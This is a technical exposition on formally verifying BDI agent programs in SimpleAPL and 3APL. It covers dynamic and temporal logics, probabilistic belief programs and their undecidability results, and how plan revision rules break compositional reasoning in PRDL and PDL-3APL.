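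Initial segments can also express success within a fixed number of steps. Under (am), the waiting agent's longest sequence of steps to breakfast is δr₃; t₃(home); δr₂; wait₃; eat₂. Let *five* be an expression for the first five steps of any run. Then φ₀ → [five]Bbreakfast is true under (am) and false under the other three strategies, so it distinguishes the strategies, which ⟨[ξ(Λ)]⟩Bbreakfast does not. This is a stronger claim than "the agent eventually eats", because a fair agent using (i) does eventually eat but may wait any number of steps first.

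### Logics for what eventually happens

The difficulty with "eventually" is a limit of PDL itself, not of the particular axioms. Alsmann, Bruse and Lange (2021), in *Separating the Expressive Power of Propositional Dynamic and Modal Fixpoint Logics*, explain that PDL can state that something eventually happens on *some* path, but has no formula for "q holds at some point on every path". Several other logics can express this, with different drawbacks.

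**Regular path temporal logic (RPTL)**, like PDL, can quantify over the finite paths described by a program, and it adds temporal operators for what happens along them. One could use it to require a charged battery throughout every path of ξ(Λ), without an extra atom or a new expression. The problem of verifying agent programs inspired the logic, and Khan (2011) proved it decidable in *The Decidability of RPTL* by translating it into automata on infinite trees. In her 2012 lecture, Alechina listed properties that hold along a path as a complication for the dynamic-logic approach and referred to RPTL for them. Because the paths are finite, quantifying over the finished runs of ξ(Λ) would still leave out the agent that waits forever.

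**PDL with a looping construct.** Another extension adds a formula repeat(α), which is true in a state if the agent can execute α over and over without end. With it, one can prove that the waiting agent has an endless run. Let A be the formula start₃ ∧ ¬fail₃ ∧ Bhome ∧ ¬Bbreakfast. Under (ni):

```
φ₀ → ⟨δr₃⟩A                    A11
A  → ⟨t₃(home); wait₃⟩A        A7, A6
```

A is true after r3 is applied, and whenever A is true, the agent can complete a round of the loop that makes A true again. Hence φ₀ → ⟨δr₃⟩repeat(t₃(home); wait₃), and at the end of each round the agent has still not eaten. Under (am) this formula is false, because A25 blocks wait₃ after the first test until the agent has applied r2.

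To prove that an agent always succeeds, one would combine a box formula for its finished runs with formulas of the form ¬repeat(α) that rule out endless ones. Tests in the repeated program can also express fairness by checking that, in each repetition, the agent has taken every neglected option or found it unavailable. Satisfiability for this extension of PDL can still be decided in exponential time. But repeat(α) needs its own axioms, which the completeness theorems for the four strategies do not cover.

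**LTL and CTL.** Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes individual infinite runs. Gψ means that ψ holds at every moment of the run, and Fψ means that it holds at some moment. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey on verifying agents built on large language models, gives the example G(¬auth → ¬access), which forbids data access whenever the agent is not authenticated. Computation tree logic (CTL) describes the tree of possible runs and combines each temporal operator with "on all paths" (A) or "on some path" (E). The claim that the waiting agent eats on every run is written F Bbreakfast in LTL and AF Bbreakfast in CTL.

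LTL can also express that every run satisfying a fairness assumption succeeds. CTL is more limited here. Alsmann and colleagues note that, unlike LTL, it cannot express "q holds only finitely often on all paths". PDL can express that one successor of a state satisfies q and another does not, which LTL cannot, and that q holds after every even number of steps, which CTL cannot. None of the three logics can express everything that another can.

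LTL and CTL formulas do not contain programs, so ξ(Λ) could not appear in F Bbreakfast. Without ξ(Λ) to fix the order of steps, the state would need more variables to track the agent's position in each plan, and the developer would build the program and the strategy into the model or describe them in separate temporal formulas.

Some logics combine the two approaches. Dynamic linear time temporal logic, which *Reasoning about Actions with Temporal Answer Sets* (2011) uses, attaches a program π to the "until" operator. The formula α U^π β means that α holds until β does, over a finite stretch of the run that forms an execution of π. A developer could use it to require the battery to stay charged until the end of a particular plan. Regular process logic also mixes programs with temporal operators, but it is impractical because the time needed to decide its formulas grows faster than any fixed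 tower of exponentials.

### From the agent's beliefs to the world

All these logics would still describe what the agent believes. A proof that ends with Bbreakfast ∧ Bwork shows that the agent has eaten and is at work only because SimpleAPL assumes that beliefs are correct and actions succeed.

The assumption is strong even for the breakfast agent. No action changes the atom `raining`, so the agent keeps its initial belief about the weather throughout the run. If the sun is out when it starts but rain begins before it leaves, it takes its sunglasses and gets wet, even though every formula proved about its beliefs remains true.

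Alechina and colleagues propose relaxing the assumption by adding the environment's state to the models. Preconditions and postconditions would then refer to the environment, and the agent could be wrong about whether they hold. The paper describes this in a few sentences and gives no axioms.

Write `umbrella` for the fact that the agent has an umbrella and Bumbrella for the belief that it has one. Suppose it can take an umbrella only if there is one in the stand. Leaving out fail₁ and the frame conditions, A6 would split into two axioms for this action:

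```
stand ∧ Bhome              → ⟨[umb₁]⟩(umbrella ∧ Bumbrella)
¬stand ∧ ¬umbrella ∧ Bhome → ⟨[umb₁]⟩(¬umbrella ∧ Bumbrella)
```

The second axiom describes an agent that does not check whether its action worked. For an agent that notices the empty stand, fail₁ would become true instead. The old rule that an action fails exactly when the agent disbelieves its precondition no longer determines which kind of agent to model, so the developer must decide.

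With these additions, one could state properties that are impossible to express now:

- Bumbrella → umbrella means that the agent is not wrongly confident of having an umbrella.
- [ξ(Λ)](norules → work) means that the agent really is at work when it has nothing left to do.

φ₀ need not describe the environment completely. If it does not mention `stand`, a proof must cover both a full and an empty stand. This is useful when the developer does not know the omitted facts, but many formulas that were provable about beliefs then have no provable counterpart about the world.

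The agent's use of goals also becomes less reliable. An agent that wrongly believes it is at work drops the goal `work`, and nothing in its program will make it try again. The operational semantics would need to include the environment in each configuration, and the correspondence theorems would have to change to match.

*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013), by contrast, deliberately leaves the real world out of its model and verifies the choices an agent makes given its beliefs. This simplifies verification and shows whether the agent would decide as a human operator would, given the same sensor information, which matters for autonomous vehicles and similar systems. The formulas about SimpleAPL can likewise be read as supporting claims about the agent's decisions. A developer needs separate evidence that the agent's sensors and actuators work.

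### A fixed vocabulary, no sensing and one agent

Because SimpleAPL has no variables, each proof applies to a fixed list of objects. For ten blocks, the relation `on(X,Y)` becomes 90 atoms if no block can be on itself. A planning goal rule with the same two variables becomes 90 rules, each with its own three control flags. The resulting proof covers only those ten blocks, so adding an eleventh requires a new proof.

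Some properties have no propositional version. *On the Verification of Belief Programs* (Liu and Lakemeyer, 2022) mentions a robot that serves coffee on request, where one would like to prove that the robot eventually serves every request. If the number of possible requests has no limit, no finite list of atoms can represent them.

The agent also learns nothing from its surroundings. Its beliefs change only when it acts, and the effects of each action are fixed in advance. Nondeterministic actions would help a little, because one could model a sensor reading as an action with several possible postconditions. In the richer version of 3APL in Alechina's lecture, for example, `moveR` may take the robot to room 2 or leave it where it is. The lecture still assumes that the robot's beliefs are correct, so the robot always knows which outcome occurred.

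A second agent would cause similar problems, since a housemate might take the umbrella between the test for rain and the next step of the plan. Alechina and colleagues expect the method to extend to systems of several agents. The existing interleaving operator could mix the agents' programs, but each agent would need its own belief and goal operators. The state would also have to include the environment, because agents' actions affect one another through it.

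### Noisy actions and sensors

Liu and Lakemeyer study belief programs for agents with uncertain beliefs, unreliable actions and unreliable sensors. Vaishak Belle and Hector Levesque introduced belief programs in 2015 as a probabilistic extension of the agent language GOLOG. These programs use the same constructions as PDL (sequence, choice, iteration and tests), but their tests refer to degrees of belief, as in "the robot is less than certain that it is at position 2".

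In the main example, a robot moves along a line to find coffee at position 2. It starts at 0 but believes it is equally likely to be at 0 or 1. When it tries to move one unit east, it moves either one unit or not at all, with equal probability, and cannot tell which. Its sensor reports coffee with probability 0.8 at position 2, 0.1 at positions 1 and 3, and 0 elsewhere. The robot wrongly believes the sensor is perfect.

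| Moment | Robot's belief about its position | Actual position |
|---|---|---|
| start | 0 or 1, each with probability 1/2 | 0 |
| after trying to move east | 0 with probability 1/4, 1 with 1/2, 2 with 1/4 | 0 or 1, each with probability 1/2 |
| after the sensor reports coffee | 2, with certainty | 1 |

Starting from 0, the robot becomes certain within two steps with probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The robot is always wrong when this happens, because it cannot have reached position 2 yet.

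Liu and Lakemeyer use this example to check whether the robot becomes certain within two steps with probability at least 0.05. The environment description requires only that the robot start at 0 or somewhere west of it. The probability is zero from any position west of 0, so the property fails.

Their property language can express only claims about the robot's beliefs and the probability of reaching them. The environment affects that probability, but a formula cannot directly state how likely the robot is to be at the coffee. Proving claims about the world therefore requires formulas that can refer to the environment, as well as models that include it.

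Liu and Lakemeyer then ask whether an algorithm could verify every belief program. Even when they exclude some known sources of undecidability, such as letting a program pick its parameters from an infinite range, the answer is mostly no for properties with no limit on the number of steps.

| Probabilities of an action's outcomes | Effects of an action | Decidable? |
|---|---|---|
| may depend on the current state | do not depend on the current state | no (Theorem 1) |
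| do not depend on the current state | may depend on the state of the things the action affects | no (Theorem 2) |
| do not depend on the current state | do not depend on the current state | left open |

The proof of Theorem 1 uses probabilistic automata, which are finite-state machines that move between states at random when they read a letter. No algorithm can decide, for every such automaton and threshold, whether some word takes the automaton to an accepting state with at least the threshold probability. Liu and Lakemeyer write a belief program that has one action for each letter and keeps choosing actions until its degree of belief that it is in an accepting state reaches the threshold. Its degrees of belief match the automaton's probabilities exactly. An algorithm that could decide whether the program can ever stop would therefore also decide the automaton problem, so no such algorithm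 exists.

(The printed formula requires the program to reach the threshold with positive probability. By the paper's own definition, this must hold for every way of choosing the actions, whereas the problem about automata asks for a single word. The formula should instead deny that the probability is zero for every way of choosing. The theorem is unaffected.)

In Theorem 2, each action's outcomes have the same odds in every state, which rules out informative sensors. The proof instead makes the effects of those outcomes depend on the state, so a random outcome changes the robot's state only if the robot is already in the right one. Verification can therefore be undecidable even for a robot that senses nothing.

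Theorem 3 shows that an algorithm can check properties with a limit on the number of steps, such as "certain within two steps", provided that they do not nest one claim about probability inside another. Each action must also have finitely many possible outcomes, and the robot's initial belief must cover finitely many possibilities. Only action sequences up to the limit matter, and the infinitely many possible starting situations fall into finitely many types, so the algorithm can check a finite probabilistic model for each type. The coffee robot has three types, for starting positions 0, −1 and anything further west. The theorem does not apply to "the robot almost certainly becomes sure *eventually*", which has no step limit.

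Despite these results, SimpleAPL's logic should remain decidable if an environment is added. The proofs of undecidability rely on degrees of belief that can take infinitely many values as a program runs, whereas the proposal by Alechina and colleagues adds only finitely many true-or-false facts. An unreliable action would need only several possible results, which PDL already allows. However, the logic could establish only whether a mistake is possible, so it could not distinguish a sensor that fails once in a thousand readings from one that fails every other time.

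## Why plan revision breaks step-by-step reasoning about plans

A SimpleAPL agent executes each plan as the programmer wrote it, or drops the plan if an action fails. An agent in full 3APL can also use plan revision rules to rewrite a plan it has already started. These rules undermine the PDL law [α;β]A ↔ [α][β]A, which lets a proof deal with a plan one step at a time.

### Rewriting the front of a plan

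A plan revision rule is written head | guard ⇝ body. If the agent believes the guard and its plan begins with the head, it may replace the head with the body. Its beliefs and the rest of the plan stay the same.

Van Riemsdijk (2006), in *Cognitive Agent Programming*, gives the example of an agent that stacks blocks. Blocks A and B are on the floor, C is on A, and the agent has adopted the plan of moving A onto B. It cannot do this while C is on A. In the rule for this situation, `move(x,y,z)` moves block x from y to z, and `Fl` is the floor:

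```
move(x,y,z) | on(u,x)  ⇝  move(u,x,Fl); move(x,y,z)
```

The agent's plan becomes "move C from A to the floor; move A from the floor onto B", and it can execute both steps.

A plan may also contain *abstract plans*, which are names such as `get_ready` that the agent cannot execute and can only replace by applying a rule. When a plan begins with an ordinary action, the agent may either execute the action or apply any rule whose head and guard match.

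### More than a procedure call

A rule such as `get_ready ⇝ take_umbrella` works like a procedure. The head, `get_ready`, is the procedure's name, and when the agent reaches it, the agent replaces it with the body, `take_umbrella`. Unlike a procedure's name, however, the head of a plan revision rule may be an ordinary action that the agent could also execute directly, and it may consist of several steps.

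Heads with several steps can match combinations that appear nowhere in the program text. Van Riemsdijk considers the plan a; c with these rules:

```
a    ⇝ b
b; c ⇝ d
c    ⇝ e
```

The first rule turns the plan into b; c, where b comes from the rule's body and c from the original plan. The second rule can then turn b; c into d. An interpreter for an ordinary procedural language keeps a program counter, which marks the current place in the text and jumps to a procedure's body when the program calls it. No such jump leads from the b in the first rule to the second rule, because whether the second rule matches also depends on what follows b in the current plan.

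### Where the sequence law fails

The standard example of van Riemsdijk and colleagues has an abstract plan p, three actions a, b and c, and two rules without guards:

```
p; a ⇝ b
p    ⇝ c
```

For example, suppose p is `get_ready`, a is `walk_work`, b is `drive_work` and c is `take_umbrella`. An agent that plans to get ready and then walk may drive instead, or it may get ready by taking its umbrella. We assume that it can always execute a, b and c.

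| What the agent runs | Possible sequences of actions |
|---|---|
| p; a as one plan | drive; or take umbrella, walk |
| p to the end, then a as a new plan | take umbrella, walk |

When p runs by itself, no a follows it, so the head p; a cannot match. By the time a runs, p is gone.

Let φ mean that the agent has an umbrella, and suppose the agent starts without one. Then [p][a]φ is true, but [p; a]φ is false because the agent may drive. PDL's law for sequences, which makes these two formulas equivalent, therefore fails.

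Only one direction of the law fails. Every run of p followed by a run of a is also a possible run of p; a, so [p; a]φ still implies [p][a]φ. A proof that treats the parts of a plan separately can leave out some runs of the whole plan, but every run it covers is possible. Such a proof is unreliable for box formulas, because φ may be false after a run that was left out. It is still safe for diamond formulas, because ⟨p⟩⟨a⟩φ implies ⟨p; a⟩φ.

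No other way of combining results about p and a can replace the law, because the outcomes of p and a alone do not determine the outcomes of p; a. For example, `get_ready` and `take_umbrella` have exactly the same outcome when they run alone, but "get ready; walk" can end with the agent driving and "take umbrella; walk" cannot. The semantics is therefore not *compositional*. Van Riemsdijk suspected that this was unavoidable but had no formal proof. This pair of plans proves it for a semantics that records only the beliefs in which a plan can end.

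### Counting rule applications

Van Riemsdijk and colleagues built plan revision dynamic logic (PRDL) to get around this problem. It limits how often the agent may revise its plan. The restricted plan π↾n is the plan π with at most n rule applications in the whole run. The formula [π↾n]φ means that φ holds at the end of every finished run of π that applies rules at most n times. n may also be −1, in which case π↾n has no runs.

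Let ε be the empty plan, and let c in the last axiom be any single step, either an action or an abstract plan. The axioms specific to PRDL are:

```
PRDL1   [π↾−1]φ
PRDL2   [p↾0]φ               if p is an abstract plan
PRDL3   [ε↾n]φ ↔ φ           if n ≥ 0
PRDL4   [c;π↾n]φ ↔ [c↾0][π↾n]φ
                   ∧ [π′↾n−1]φ for every plan π′ that one
                     rule application can make from c;π
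                             if n ≥ 0
```

PRDL1 and PRDL2 are true because the restricted plans in them have no finished runs. PRDL4 is the main axiom and covers the two things an agent with the plan c;π can do. The agent can execute c, which leaves π and the same bound, or apply a rule, which gives a new plan and uses up one of the n allowed applications. c↾0 means executing c without revising it.

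For the umbrella example with one permitted rule application, the axioms give:

```
[p;a↾1]φ ↔ [p↾0][a↾1]φ ∧ [b↾0]φ ∧ [c;a↾0]φ     PRDL4
         ↔ [b↾0]φ ∧ [c;a↾0]φ                   PRDL2
         ↔ [b↾0]φ ∧ [c↾0][a↾0]φ                PRDL4
```

The result requires φ to hold both after driving and after taking the umbrella and walking. PRDL4 accounts for the driving run because it applies rules to the whole plan p;a before separating p from a. Larger bounds give the same result, since neither run uses more than one rule.

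With bound 0 no rule can apply, so the usual law is valid again:

[π1;π2↾0]φ ↔ [π1↾0][π2↾0]φ

The completeness proof relies on PRDL4. Each use either shortens the plan or lowers the bound, so repeated use eventually turns any formula into one in which every bound is 0. Ordinary PDL reasoning can then finish the proof.

The published completeness theorem needs another axiom. In PDL an atomic program may have several outcomes, but in this version of 3APL an action has at most one outcome for any given beliefs. The formula ⟨a↾0⟩φ → [a↾0]φ is therefore true for every agent and every action a. It has to be added as an axiom because it does not follow from the existing ones, which would remain true if actions had several outcomes.

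Negation is also ambiguous. The logic has no belief operator B, and its definitions allow ¬`raining` to mean either that the agent believes it is not raining or that the agent does not believe it is raining. The two readings differ if the agent has no belief either way. SimpleAPL's closed-world assumption would remove the ambiguity.

### From every bound to the unrestricted plan

A developer wants to know about π itself, without a bound. Every finished run contains finitely many rule applications, so it is a run of π↾n for some n. Hence [π]φ is true exactly if [π↾n]φ is true for every n. The corresponding inference rule has infinitely many premises:

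```
[π↾0]φ    [π↾1]φ    [π↾2]φ    …
---------------------------------
              [π]φ
```

The rule is sound, but a proof that uses it directly is infinitely long, so no computer can check it line by line. PDL has a finite induction axiom for loops written as α*, but plan revision creates repetition without any α* in the plan.

Removing the bounds from PRDL4 would not help. The resulting equivalence is true, but with a rule such as a ⇝ a;a, it reduces [a]φ to a claim about a;a, then to one about a;a;a, and so on forever.

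Van Riemsdijk and colleagues instead propose induction on n, proving [π↾0]φ and then deriving [π↾n+1]φ from [π↾n]φ for an arbitrary n. In one of their examples, the only rule is a ⇝ a;a, and executing a always makes φ true, whatever the agent believed before. For instance, a robot may decide to scrub twice wherever its plan includes scrubbing once. The claim is that [a↾n]φ is true for every n.

The base case, [a↾0]φ, is the assumption about a. The step from 1 to 2 shows how the induction works:

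```
[a↾2]φ ↔ [a↾0]φ ∧ [a;a↾1]φ                     PRDL4, PRDL3
       ↔ [a↾0]φ ∧ [a↾0][a↾1]φ ∧ [a;a;a↾0]φ     PRDL4
```

1. [a↾0]φ is true by assumption.
2. [a↾1]φ is the induction hypothesis. Since it holds whatever the agent believes, it also holds after a, which gives [a↾0][a↾1]φ.
3. With bound 0 the plan a;a;a splits into a;a and a. The last a makes φ true, so [a;a;a↾0]φ is true.

For the general step, write aᵏ for k copies of a. Repeated use of PRDL4 turns [a↾n+1]φ into this conjunction:

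```
[a↾0]φ ∧ [a↾0][a↾n]φ ∧ [a↾0][a²↾n−1]φ ∧ … ∧ [a↾0][aⁿ↾1]φ ∧ [aⁿ⁺²↾0]φ
```

The middle part requires [a↾n]φ, [a²↾n−1]φ and so on, down to [aⁿ↾1]φ. The formula [a↾n]φ is the induction hypothesis, and the others follow from it by PRDL4, because each use of the rule adds an a and lowers the bound by one. The first and last conjuncts are true for the same reasons as before. So [a↾n+1]φ is true, and [a]φ follows by the infinitary rule.

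A much shorter argument is that the rule can only add copies of a, so every finished run executes a at least once, and the last a makes φ true. But this argument requires working out, outside the logic, which action sequences the rules can generate, and this is harder for larger sets of rules. Adding even one rule, a;a;a ⇝ b, lengthens the formal proof, because the proof must also cover plans that begin with b.

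Automation is difficult because the bound is not a variable of the logic. Each [π↾n]φ is a separate formula, so the induction is an argument about PRDL proofs rather than a PRDL proof. A proof assistant could check such an argument if someone formalised PRDL in it, but someone would still have to find a suitable induction. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues call the method "fairly complicated" even for their small examples, and leave open whether a computer could carry it out.

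Checking a single, fully specified agent is more promising. Actions and rules change only the front of the plan, so the plan behaves like a stack. If the agent has finitely many possible belief bases, it is therefore a pushdown automaton, a finite-state machine with a stack. Standard algorithms can compute every belief base in which such an agent can finish, which decides whether [π]φ holds without an infinitary rule. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues did not develop this approach, but they named formal language theory, which includes the study of pushdown automata, as a direction for future research.

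### Why procedures are easier to verify

Proofs about recursive procedures also use induction, but in a more convenient form. Scott's induction rule lets one assume the desired result for the calls inside a procedure's body, prove it for the whole body, and conclude that it holds for the procedure.

Suppose the procedure `tidy` stops if the room is tidy, and otherwise executes `pick_up; tidy`. To prove that the room is tidy whenever the procedure finishes, there are two cases:

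1. If the procedure stops at once, the room is already tidy.
2. Otherwise, the agent picks something up and calls `tidy` again. By assumption, the room is tidy when this inner call finishes.

The second case treats `pick_up` and `tidy` separately. If the agent also had the plan revision rule `pick_up; tidy ⇝ shut_door`, it could shut the door while the room was still untidy, and the proof would not cover this run.

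Scott's rule has another problem with plan revision. A procedure has only one body, so anything proved about the body also holds for the call. But a plan may match several rules, or begin with an action that the agent can execute directly, so a proof about one rule's body covers only some of the ways the agent can proceed.

The two kinds of induction are closely related, since Scott's rule in effect counts how deeply the calls are nested. However, one can prove a result about a procedure once and reuse it wherever the procedure occurs. A PRDL result about π may not hold when other steps follow π, so the proof has to start again from the longer plan.

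### Rules that allow a plan to be split

The sequence law always holds if every head is a single step. Such rules are little more than procedures, however, so van Riemsdijk looked for a weaker restriction. The resulting condition is that no ending of a rule's body, including the whole body, may also be the beginning of a longer head in any rule in the set.

| Rules | Permitted? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
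| p; a ⇝ b and p ⇝ c | yes | neither b nor c is the beginning of p; a |
| a ⇝ a;a | yes | the only head has one step |
| a ⇝ a;a and a;a;a ⇝ b | no | the body a;a is the beginning of a;a;a |
| a ⇝ b, b;c ⇝ d and c ⇝ e | no | the body b is the beginning of b;c |

Under this condition, once the agent has replaced a head with a body, it must finish the body, including any revisions of it, before it can touch the rest of the plan. To reach further, a later rule would need a head that starts with the remaining part of a body and continues into the steps behind it, which is what the condition forbids. For a plan that begins with the step a, this gives:

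```
[a;π]φ ↔ [a↾0][π]φ
         ∧ [body][rest]φ for every rule that matches a;π
```

Here, *rest* is the part of a;π that follows the rule's head. PRDL4 keeps the body and the rest together as one plan. This equivalence separates them, so a proof can deal with each in turn.

The sequence law can still fail when the condition holds. The rules of the umbrella example satisfy the condition, but [p; a]φ and [p][a]φ still differ. The equivalence avoids this problem because it splits a plan only after an executed action or after the head of a matching rule, never in the middle of a head.

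The condition rules out revisions that respond to earlier revisions. Suppose an agent plans to walk to work and buy coffee on the way, and has these rules:

```
walk            ⇝ bus
bus; buy_coffee ⇝ bus; office_coffee
```

The second rule is sensible because the bus does not stop at the café. But the condition forbids this pair, since `bus` is both the body of the first rule and the start of the second rule's head. The programmer could replace the second rule with `walk; buy_coffee ⇝ bus; office_coffee`, but would have to anticipate every such combination. Adding a single rule can also break the condition for the whole set, and then the proofs that relied on the equivalence no longer hold.

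The loss may not matter for many programs. All the heads in the block-stacking program have one step, so it satisfies the condition.

Van Riemsdijk sketches a proof rule based on the restricted form, but one of its premises needs correcting. That premise concerns the first action of the plan, including any revisions of that action. For a plan with only one action, this is the same claim the rule is meant to prove. The premise should concern only the execution of the action, as a↾0 does. A complete proof system would also need an induction rule. Van Riemsdijk expected a version of Scott's rule to work, but left this for later research.

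### What the logic leaves out

PRDL describes an agent with beliefs and one plan. It has no goals and no planning goal rules, so it cannot express why the agent adopted the plan or whether it will adopt another. Because the agent has only one plan, PRDL also cannot express the interleaving of plans.

The rules in PRDL have no guards either. Without its guard, the block-stacking rule would let the agent plan to clear a block that has nothing on it. According to van Riemsdijk, adding guards would not be fundamentally difficult. Since applying a rule does not change the agent's beliefs, it should be enough to replace each [π′↾n−1]φ in PRDL4 with guard → [π′↾n−1]φ.

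The logic also does not specify whether the agent prefers to act or to revise. Van Riemsdijk calls an agent "thoughtful and passive" if its interpreter applies a rule whenever it can, and bold if its interpreter favours actions. As with strategy (i) in SimpleAPL, a box formula proved without fixing the preference holds for both agents, but some properties of the bold agent cannot be proved this way.

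Such preferences can be represented by writing the interpreter as a program with two basic instructions, "execute the next action" and "apply rule ρ". Van Riemsdijk gives these interpreter programs a compositional semantics, which is possible because the instructions treat the agent's whole plan as data. The plan itself is still just as hard to split into parts.

PRDL's box formulas, like the others, cover only runs that finish. With the rule a ⇝ a;a, the passive agent keeps lengthening its plan and never executes a, so [a]φ is true because no run finishes. The formula is also true if a can never be executed. Alechina and colleagues later addressed blocked plans with a logic in which the agent revises a plan when its next action cannot be executed.

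## A logic that says which plan the agent has

In PRDL, the plan appears inside the box operator, so a proof has to deal with the whole plan at once. *Reasoning about plan revision in BDI agent programs* (2011) makes the plan part of the agent's state. Alechina and colleagues add an operator for the agent's current plan, treat each revision as a separate step, and give a complete axiomatisation of the resulting logic. Alechina calls the logic PDL-3APL in her 2012 lecture, and the axioms below follow that lecture.

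The agent again has goals and planning goal rules, and it also has plan revision rules. It follows the non-interleaved strategy, so it never has more than one plan. It revises that plan only when the next step cannot run, whereas an agent in PRDL may also revise a plan it could execute.

### Having a plan and being able to carry it out

The formula Pκ(π) means that the agent has the plan π, which it adopted for the goal κ. Here π is what remains of the plan, so the formula changes with every step. The formula Pε means that the agent has no plan. In every state, exactly one of these formulas is true.

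Ordinary dynamic logic has no operator for stating which plan an agent has. Suppose an agent can reach p by executing a and then b, or c and then d. Then ⟨a;b⟩p and ⟨c;d⟩p are both true, whichever route the agent is going to take. Alechina suggests that game logics could use a similar operator to state that a player *is going to* play a strategy, rather than what would happen *if* the player did.

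She knew of only one other logic with such an operator, which Doan Thu Trang, Logan and Alechina had presented in *Verifying Dribble Agents*. The paper appeared in *Declarative Agent Languages and Technologies*, the workshop notes edited by Baldoni, Bentahar and colleagues (2009). Dribble is a relative of 3APL, and its logic extends CTL instead of PDL.

In PDL-3APL, the operator also controls what the agent can do. Axiom BA2 prevents an agent with the plan a;b from executing c. The SimpleAPL logic has no such axiom because its program translation alone keeps track of the order of steps.

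The sequence law [ρ₁;ρ₂]φ ↔ [ρ₁][ρ₂]φ is valid again because the state after ρ₁ includes the remaining plan, which determines what can follow, and a revision happens only where the program contains a revision step. Repeated revision is ordinary iteration, so proofs can use PDL's finite induction axiom instead of PRDL's infinitary rule.

Second, if U is the union of all atomic programs, [U*]ψ becomes usable as a safety check. In the SimpleAPL logic, this formula also covered steps that no plan called for. Here it covers exactly the states in the agent's runs, including those in mid-plan, provided that BA2 also forbids actions when the agent has no plan. As printed, BA2 covers only agents that have a plan.

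### A robot whose move may fail

Actions in PDL-3APL can have several outcomes, so the `moveR` action of the lecture's cleaning robot may leave it in room 1. To complete the program, assume that a slower action, `slowR`, always reaches room 2 and that the charger is there:

```
BeliefUpdates:
  {room1} moveR  {}, {-room1, room2}
  {room1} slowR  {-room1, room2}
  {room2} charge {battery}

Beliefs:
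  room1

PG rules:
  r: <- -battery |
       if room2 then {charge} else {moveR; charge}

PR rules:
  p: charge <- room1 | {slowR; charge}
```

The revision rule p applies if the robot's remaining plan is `charge`, that step cannot run, and the robot believes it is in room 1. The robot then replaces the plan with `slowR; charge`.

The rule for a failed `moveR` has `charge` on its left because `charge` is the first step that cannot run. A failed `moveR` still runs, with the outcome that changes nothing, and the robot removes it from the plan.

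With two possible outcomes, the box and diamond formulas for `moveR` need separate axioms. BA1 guarantees at least one run for each outcome, and BA3 guarantees that every run has one of the listed outcomes. When the robot is in room 1 and its plan begins with `moveR`, they give:

⟨moveR⟩Broom1 ∧ ⟨moveR⟩Broom2 ∧ [moveR](Broom1 ∨ Broom2)

### The exceptional state

The proposition x marks an exceptional state, which the agent enters when the next step of its plan cannot run. The main axioms, with δpⱼ for applying revision rule pⱼ, are:

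```
BA1  ¬x ∧ Pκ(α;π) ∧ precᵢ(α) ∧ ψ ∧ ψ′
       → ⟨α⟩( (postᵢⱼ(α) ∧ ¬Bκ ∧ Pκ(π) ∧ ψ)
            ∨ (postᵢⱼ(α) ∧ Bκ ∧ x ∧ Pε ∧ ψ′) )
BA5  ¬x ∧ Pκ(α;π) ∧ noprec(α) ∧ ψ → ⟨[α]⟩(x ∧ ψ)
BA8  x ∧ ψ → ⟨[u]⟩ψ
PG1  Pε ∧ condᵢ ∧ ψ → ⟨[δrᵢ]⟩(¬x ∧ Pκᵢ(πᵢ) ∧ ψ)
PG2  ¬Pε ∨ ¬condᵢ → [δrᵢ]⊥
PR1  x ∧ Pκ(πⱼ) ∧ βⱼ ∧ ψ → ⟨[δpⱼ]⟩(¬x ∧ Pκ(π′ⱼ) ∧ ψ)
PR2  ¬x ∨ (Pκ(πⱼ) for no κ) ∨ ¬βⱼ → [δpⱼ]⊥
```

As before, ψ and ψ′ are frame conditions. Bκ means that the agent's beliefs satisfy κ. In words:

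- **BA1:** if an action's precondition holds, each of its outcomes is possible. The agent keeps the rest of the plan, unless the outcome achieves the plan's goal.
- **BA5:** if none of the action's preconditions holds, x becomes true, and the agent keeps the plan, including the action that could not run.
- **BA8:** while x is true, every action, test or abstract plan u leaves the state as it is.
- **PG1 and PG2:** the agent can adopt a plan if it has no plan and the rule's goal and belief conditions hold, and in no other case. Adopting a plan makes x false.
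- **PR1 and PR2:** the agent can revise its plan if x is true, the plan is the one on the left of the rule, and the agent believes the rule's condition, and in no other case. Revising the plan makes x false.

(The lecture prints PR2 with a single κ. An agent with the plan πⱼ for one goal lacks that plan for every other goal, so PR2 would then forbid the revision that PR1 permits.)

Axioms BA6 and BA7 also make x true, either when a standalone test such as `room2?` is false or when the agent reaches an abstract plan. In the second case, x marks the point where a rule has to expand the abstract plan, rather than a failure. CP2 moves the agent past an `if` whose condition is false, and CP5 prevents it from taking the wrong branch.

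The run in which `moveR` leaves the robot in room 1 goes as follows:

| Step | Axiom | Beliefs afterwards | Plan afterwards | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | | room1 | none | false |
| δr | PG1 | room1 | if room2 … | false |
| t(¬room2) | CP2 | room1 | moveR; charge | false |
| moveR, without effect | BA1 | room1 | charge | false |
| charge, which cannot run | BA5 | room1 | charge | true |
| δp | PR1 | room1 | slowR; charge | false |
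| slowR | BA1 | room2 | charge | false |
| charge | BA1 | room2, battery | none | false |

### Steps left over after a failure

In this run `charge` was the last step, so BA8 had nothing to do. It matters when a plan continues after the step that cannot run. Take the robot's rule for cleaning room 2, and suppose that the battery is charged and `moveR` again leaves the robot in room 1:

```
clean2 <- battery |
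  if room2 then {suck} else {moveR; suck}
```

The next step is `suck`, which works in either room. The robot cleans room 1, its battery goes flat, and the plan ends with room 2 still dirty. x is never true, so no revision rule can help. An exceptional state shows that a step cannot run, but an earlier step may go wrong without leading to such a state.

The programmer can make the failure visible by changing the second branch to `moveR; room2?; suck` and adding a rule for a false test:

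```
room2?; suck <- room1 | {slowR; suck}
```

Now the test makes x true. Although `suck` could run in room 1, BA8 ensures that it changes nothing, as A3 did for the rest of a failed plan in SimpleAPL. The revision rule then installs `slowR; suck`, x becomes false, and the robot cleans room 2.

The same device handles a plan that achieves its goal early. A SimpleAPL agent carries out the remaining steps anyway, whereas this agent drops them. The second half of BA1 makes x true and the plan base empty, so BA8 can skip the rest of the PDL expression. Therefore x ∧ ¬Pε means that the agent has a plan it cannot continue, and x ∧ Pε means that it has dropped a plan whose goal it achieved.

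Dropping the plan is sometimes harmful. Suppose the robot is in room 2, where the charger is, and adopts a plan using the rule `clean2 <- battery | suck; charge`. In SimpleAPL, it cleans the room and then recharges. Under BA1, it drops the plan as soon as the room is clean and is left with a flat battery.

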